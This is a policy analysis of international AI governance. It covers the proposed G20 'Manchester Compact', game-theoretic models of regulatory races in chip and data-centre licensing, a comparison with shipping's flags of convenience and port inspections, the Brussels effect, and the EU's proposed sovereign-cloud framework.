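Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wants leaders of the G20 group of large economies, whose presidency Britain holds in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would have four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

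These principles are broad. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. But nothing announced so far would require a country to accept another country's test results, or penalise a country for ignoring the standards.

Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The offer resembles the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues designed for states without their own regulators, and it doesn't require a treaty. AISI has enough money to make the offer credible, but its access to unreleased American models depends on American goodwill, as Britain learned in September. A Kenyan government that relied on AISI would also depend on that goodwill, and it would have no influence in Washington.

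Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers will seek common international standards before they introduce dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This order is risky because Britain has no AI licence that other countries could recognise in return for Britain recognising theirs. But a British law passed now might need rewriting if the G20 agreed on something different.

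In September 2025 American officials rejected a central UN rulebook for AI but supported cooperation with "like-minded nations", according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. They might accept standards they had helped write and that a small group of countries adopted voluntarily. Voluntary adoption by a small group would suit a testing protocol better than a system of trade penalties.

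Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico analysis from early December, reports that few people know what form the compact will take. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions called the approach almost a "coalition of the willing", and another thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami, where he takes over the presidency from Trump, and begin private talks instead. Negotiators would then have until the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

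## What makes licensing terms stricter or looser

The G20 may agree on common AI standards in 2027, but so far governments have mostly changed their licensing terms unilaterally. Scholars of regulatory competition, who study how governments react to each other's rules, have several explanations for these changes.

### The race to the bottom and other explanations

In a race to the bottom, one state relaxes its rules to attract companies that can move. Its neighbours lose business and relax their rules too, until all of them have weaker rules than they wanted. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking and found that such races are rare. For a race to occur, companies must move because of differences in regulation, and governments must set their rules to influence those moves. More often, domestic politics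 keeps countries' rules different. When rules converge, it is usually because governments deliberately harmonised them or copied each other.

Singapore probably meets the first of these conditions. A Reuters report in The Standard (2026) describes Chinese firms setting up offices there to reduce the risks from US-China tension, a practice known as "Singapore-washing". It is much less clear that Singapore set its rules to attract them. Singapore did not limit the renting of chips to Chinese companies, but neither did most other countries.

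Other forces can make terms stricter. A company that must meet strict rules to sell in a large market may find it cheaper to make one product that meets those rules for everyone. A country that supplies something scarce can refuse to sell it to places whose rules it dislikes. Accidents and scandals make voters demand more control. But buyers who lose their supply have a reason to build substitutes, which weakens the supplier's leverage.

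States may also drift towards mainstream rules. *The Race to the Middle* (2025), a law article about American states, argues that this happens partly because companies like familiar rules, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and mainstream laws are less likely to provoke federal intervention. The frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois fit this account because they follow California's, but members of Congress have still tried to override them.

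### Two states and one industry

Suppose two states compete for data-centre business worth 20. If their licensing terms are equally strict, they split the business evenly, and if one has looser terms, it gets all of it. Each state with loose terms causes harm of 12, for example because criminals rent its computers for cyberattacks, and half of that harm falls on each state. The table gives State A's result first and State B's second.

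| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 10, 10 | −6, 14 |
| A loose | 14, −6 | −2, −2 |

If only A is loose, it gets all the business and half the harm (20 − 6 = 14), while B gets no business and the other half of the harm (0 − 6 = −6). If both are loose, they share the business again, but the total harm doubles and each still bears half (10 − 12 = −2).

Whatever B does, A gains 4 by choosing loose terms. It gets 14 instead of 10 if B is strict, and −2 instead of −6 if B is loose. B faces the same payoffs, so both choose loose terms and get −2 each, although they would get 10 each if both were strict.

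This depends on how much of the business can move. If only some of a strict state's business would move to a looser neighbour, the neighbour gains less than 10 from loosening but still suffers 6 in harm. Loosening is worthwhile only if more than 60% of the strict state's business would move. Data centres need power, cables and nearby customers, so the real share could well be lower.

This result also depends on half of the harm a state causes falling on its neighbour. If each state suffered all the harm it caused, a state that loosened alone would get 20 − 12 = 8, which is less than the 10 it would get if both stayed strict. If its neighbour had already loosened, it would get 0 by staying strict and −2 by loosening too, so neither state would loosen. The original assumption fits AI fairly well, because someone can use a model trained in one country to attack a hospital in another.

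The numbers are invented, and formal models of AI regulation are not much more developed. The game theory paper *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) leaves company relocation and competition between regulators to future work.

### A supplier with a penalty, and then a second supplier

Now suppose both states buy their chips from one country, which withholds enough chips from any state with loose terms to lower its payoff by 6. A state that loosens alone gets 14 − 6 = 8, less than the 10 it would get by staying strict. If its neighbour has loosened, it gets −2 − 6 = −8 by loosening too, less than the −6 it would get by staying strict. Strict terms are now better in both cases, as they would be with any penalty above 4. If both states believe the supplier will apply the penalty, both stay strict and get 10 instead of −2, and the supplier never has to apply it.

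The states gain from this only if the supplier is preventing something they also consider harmful. Malaysia may not think that renting chips to ByteDance harms Malaysians. If the states see no harm, a state that loosens alone gets 20, and the penalty has to exceed 10 to keep it strict. This may be one reason the United States also threatens trade measures against host states that tolerate evasion.

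A second chip supplier that sells without conditions weakens the penalty because its chips, though they may be worse, offset part of the loss when the first supplier withholds its own. If they offset half, the penalty falls from 6 to 3. A state whose neighbour is strict then gets 11 by loosening and 10 by staying strict. If its neighbour is loose, it gets −5 by loosening and −6 by staying strict, so both states loosen again. The penalty of 6 deters loosening only if the second supplier's chips offset less than a third of the loss.

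The first supplier could double the penalty to 12, and the rival would then have to replace more than two thirds of the loss. But a higher penalty also makes the rival's chips more valuable to buyers, which gives the rival more reason to invest in them. The first supplier could instead try to keep the rival's chips out of use, as BIS did with Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025.

### What happened in shipping

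Shipping has had this kind of competition for much longer than AI. A ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country, the flag state, is responsible for inspecting the ship and certifying its crew. Shipbreaking Platform's *Flags of Convenience* uses the term "flags of convenience" for registries that are open to foreign shipowners and offer benefits such as lower taxes. It cites a United Nations figure that almost 73% of the world fleet flies the flag of a country other than its owners' own.

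Both conditions for a race to the bottom seem to hold in shipping. Shipowners can change flags without moving their ships or offices, and some small states earn money from registration. *Flag state performance*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation, says that owners who choose a more reputable flag can be at a competitive disadvantage.

Some of the evidence supports the pessimists. Vuillemey's *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* finds that shipping companies have come to evade regulation and liability systematically. They put each ship in its own subsidiary, so if a ship sinks and spills oil, the victims may only be able to sue a company with no assets left. They also use "last-voyage flags" to escape responsibility for ships at the end of their lives.

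Port states have pushed in the other direction. Under port state control, a country can inspect any foreign ship that calls at its ports and detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. According to PortEconomics' *Port state control inspections in the EU*, outcry over a series of accidents in the late twentieth century led to regional agreements on these inspections, beginning with the Paris memorandum. The *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table* (2026) explains that port inspections supplement the work of flag states, which still have the primary duty to enforce international standards.

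Inspections seem to improve ships. Using Swedish records from 1996 to 2001, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff found in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* that ships had 63% fewer reported deficiencies at the next inspection. The figure comes from 874 repeat inspections, so it leaves out any ship whose owner avoided a second one. Some owners do try to avoid inspection. In *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff (2011) studied 7,500 vessels over six years and found that ships in worse condition were more likely to change flag, as were ships that had changed flag before.

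The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, may matter less to whether a port detains it than the organisation that surveys it for that state. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, found that the main contributors to detention were the ship's age (40%), the surveying organisation (31%) and the place of inspection (17%). If AI followed the same pattern, a regulator that received a foreign safety certificate would learn more from which laboratory did the testing than from which country the certificate came from.

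DeSombre, in *Flagging Standards*, concludes that states, international organisations and campaigners can offset the economic advantages of low standards by together excluding low-standard ships from the benefits of global trade. The International Chamber of Shipping (2025), an industry body, notes that many open registers are now on the white lists of the Paris and Tokyo inspection agreements. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to check. Competition between registers has apparently made it easier for owners to escape liability, while port inspections have kept many ships in better condition than their flags alone would have required.

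The United States may go further. According to Global Financial Integrity, the Federal Maritime Commission began investigating open registries in May 2025 and can charge a ship up to $1 million per voyage or ban certain cargoes.

A port inspector can detain a bad ship and let a good one with the same flag leave. The American licence for five countries affects every locally owned data centre in them, however carefully the operator checks its customers, so a firm in Kuala Lumpur has less to gain from high standards than a shipowner has. But BIS has dealt with changes of registration better than the shipping authorities have, because it looks at where the ultimate parent is based.

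### The Brussels effect

Large markets can also raise standards abroad. Anu Bradford, a law professor, called the European version the Brussels effect. According to *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), she argues that companies that need access to the EU market often adopt its rules even where those rules have no legal force. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Foreign legislatures may also copy EU rules.

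A company will extend European terms to the world only if that costs less than keeping two versions. Suppose applying them everywhere would cost €30 million a year. The company would do so if running a separate European version cost €50 million a year, but would keep two versions if it cost €5 million.

AI may be closer to the second case. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, relay an argument that contrasts the AI Act with the EU's data protection law. Companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed their data to comply with the data protection law, and then had no reason to keep weaker systems elsewhere. A developer can comply with most AI rules by giving European customers more documents while selling the same model everywhere. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's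 code of practice apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market would be expensive.

The arguments seem right about different duties. A model trained to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon will refuse them in Texas too, but a developer's Texan customers gain nothing when it reports an incident to the AI Office.

There is little evidence that other countries are copying the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that Peru has two AI laws resembling the European one and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. None outside the EU legally required model developers to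 evaluate their models.

That sample leaves out the American states, where the case for European influence might be stronger. The three state laws require safety frameworks, as the EU's code does, but California's higher compute threshold and narrower definition of risk suggest that its legislators did not simply copy the Act.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* forecast a limited Brussels effect, which looks about right so far. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, considers viewing the Act instead as one approach among several that regulators can learn from. Lancieri and colleagues expected "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on independence over matters such as computing infrastructure and cooperate where alignment benefits them. The chip rules of 2026 fit that forecast well.

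### Sorting the AI cases

The main changes in AI terms since 2025 each fit at least one of these mechanisms, but usually something else could explain them too.

| Change | Direction | Mechanism it fits | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Looser | Fear that buyers would find substitutes | A new administration |
| Malaysia requires permits for American AI chips, July 2025 | Stricter | Pressure from a supplier | Malaysia's own reputation with investors |
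| US permits H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Looser | Fear of substitutes | Tariff revenue and Nvidia's lobbying |
| US restricts Fable 5, June 2026 | Stricter | An incident | The government's dispute with Anthropic |
| EU postpones duties for high-risk AI, July 2026 | Looser | Competition for business | American pressure |
| US licenses remote access, November 2026 | Stricter | An incident | Older plans to close a known gap |

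Only the European change looks much like a race for business. The EU amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which *MARLA* (2026) lists as in force since 27 July. According to National Law Review, the amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it also banned AI-generated intimate imagery, so it did not only loosen the rules. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes a new Commission committed to competitiveness and simpler regulation, facing an American government that favoured light oversight. The effect of the Commission's own priorities is hard to separate from that of American pressure, because European leaders feared falling behind the United States whether or not Washington pressed them.

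Incidents probably explain the timing of some rules better than their content. The remote-access rule came days after Jensen Huang's resignation drew attention to Megaspeed, but officials could hardly have drafted such a detailed text in that time, and BIS had long wanted a law on the subject. More incidents also do not necessarily lead to more binding rules. Schwab and colleagues cite a database that recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, yet most of the provisions they mapped were not binding.

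Analysts disagree about whether business will leave places with stricter terms. In The Business Times, DBS expects the November rule to shift investment towards jurisdictions with fewer hurdles, while CGS International thinks Singapore could gain over time as a trusted hub for customers who comply. Both could happen if Chinese tenants go elsewhere and American ones stay, which would give Singapore a commercial reason to keep its terms strict.

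### Europe's plan for a sovereign cloud

In June 2026 the EU proposed to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stagnated. Three foreign companies hold over 70% of the market.

The proposal would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. The expected shares of public-sector use in the table come from the German article *Cloud* (2026) and, for level 4, from Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026).

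| Level | Main requirement | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and infrastructure in the EU | 70% |
| 2 | Safeguards against foreign access and shutdown | 20% |
| 3 | European ownership and control, with possible exceptions | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain | 1% |

A provider would apply to the authority of the member state where it has its main establishment. It would assess itself for level 1 and need an independent audit for the other levels. The authority would have 60 days to decide and would then send a draft approval to the other member states, which would have another 60 days to object. If none objected, the approval would be valid throughout the Union. The Commission could settle disputes with a binding decision.

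This is mutual recognition, and it could bring the problem of ship registration into the EU, because a provider might put its head office in the country with the most lenient authority. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators warned of "label shopping" when they presented their draft report on 11 November, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They want common standards and accredited auditors. The 60-day review would give other countries a check somewhat like a port inspection, but it would rely mostly on documents.

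The proposal also includes a form of unilateral recognition. The Commission could let companies from an "associated" country qualify for level 3 if that country keeps its cloud and procurement markets open to European providers and the EU has formally accepted its data protection. The country must also have no measures that force providers to disrupt their service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. Read literally, that last condition seems to exclude the United States because of its export controls. But the Commission would make the decision, and *Cloud* cites a report that the draft does not rule out American companies.

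The European Commission proposed the Act nine days before Anthropic's shutdown. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* (2026) argues that the shutdown made the subject more urgent than any policy paper could have. But the Act would have done little for a European company that lost Fable 5 that evening. It mainly covers cloud services for public bodies, and its preference for European technology in bids for innovative cloud services and AI systems would count for 15 points out of 120, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in September that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. If Europe takes that approach, it will keep buying frontier models from countries that can withhold them.

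European data centres will also keep depending on foreign chips. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) reports that the EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones. A level 4 data centre in Lyon might be safe from an American order to switch off its service but still need an American supplier for its next servers. The plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity would cost about €200 billion, mostly from private investors, according to Mondaq's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations* (2026). Negotiators aim to adopt the Act in late 2027.

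Models may be easier to replace than chips. The Solicitors Journal (2026) notes that open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen often match larger closed ones within months, on much less hardware. If access to American models were cut off, a Spanish company that keeps an open model in reserve could continue working, with some loss of quality.

### Chinese chips as the second supplier

China is the only country close to becoming the second supplier in the example. The day after BIS issued the remote-access rule, shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 7%, while Alibaba fell 5% and Tencent 3%. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Reuters that losing remote access creates a severe short-term shortage of computing for Chinese companies but is "a massive long-term catalyst for decoupling". The share prices reflect what investors expected that day and don't measure how many good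 chips SMIC can make.

American controls are only part of the reason China is replacing American chips with its own. Beijing kept out many of the H200s that Washington had cleared, and it might have continued to support Chinese chipmakers even if the United States had removed every restriction. Loosening American terms would therefore not necessarily slow the substitution.

For now, Chinese chips do not seem to be replacing much of what the United States withholds. The unofficial price of H200 servers in China tripled within a year, which would be unlikely if Chinese chips served buyers as well as H200s do. As long as Chinese companies are short of computing power, Chinese chipmakers probably have few advanced chips to spare for Malaysia or Brazil.
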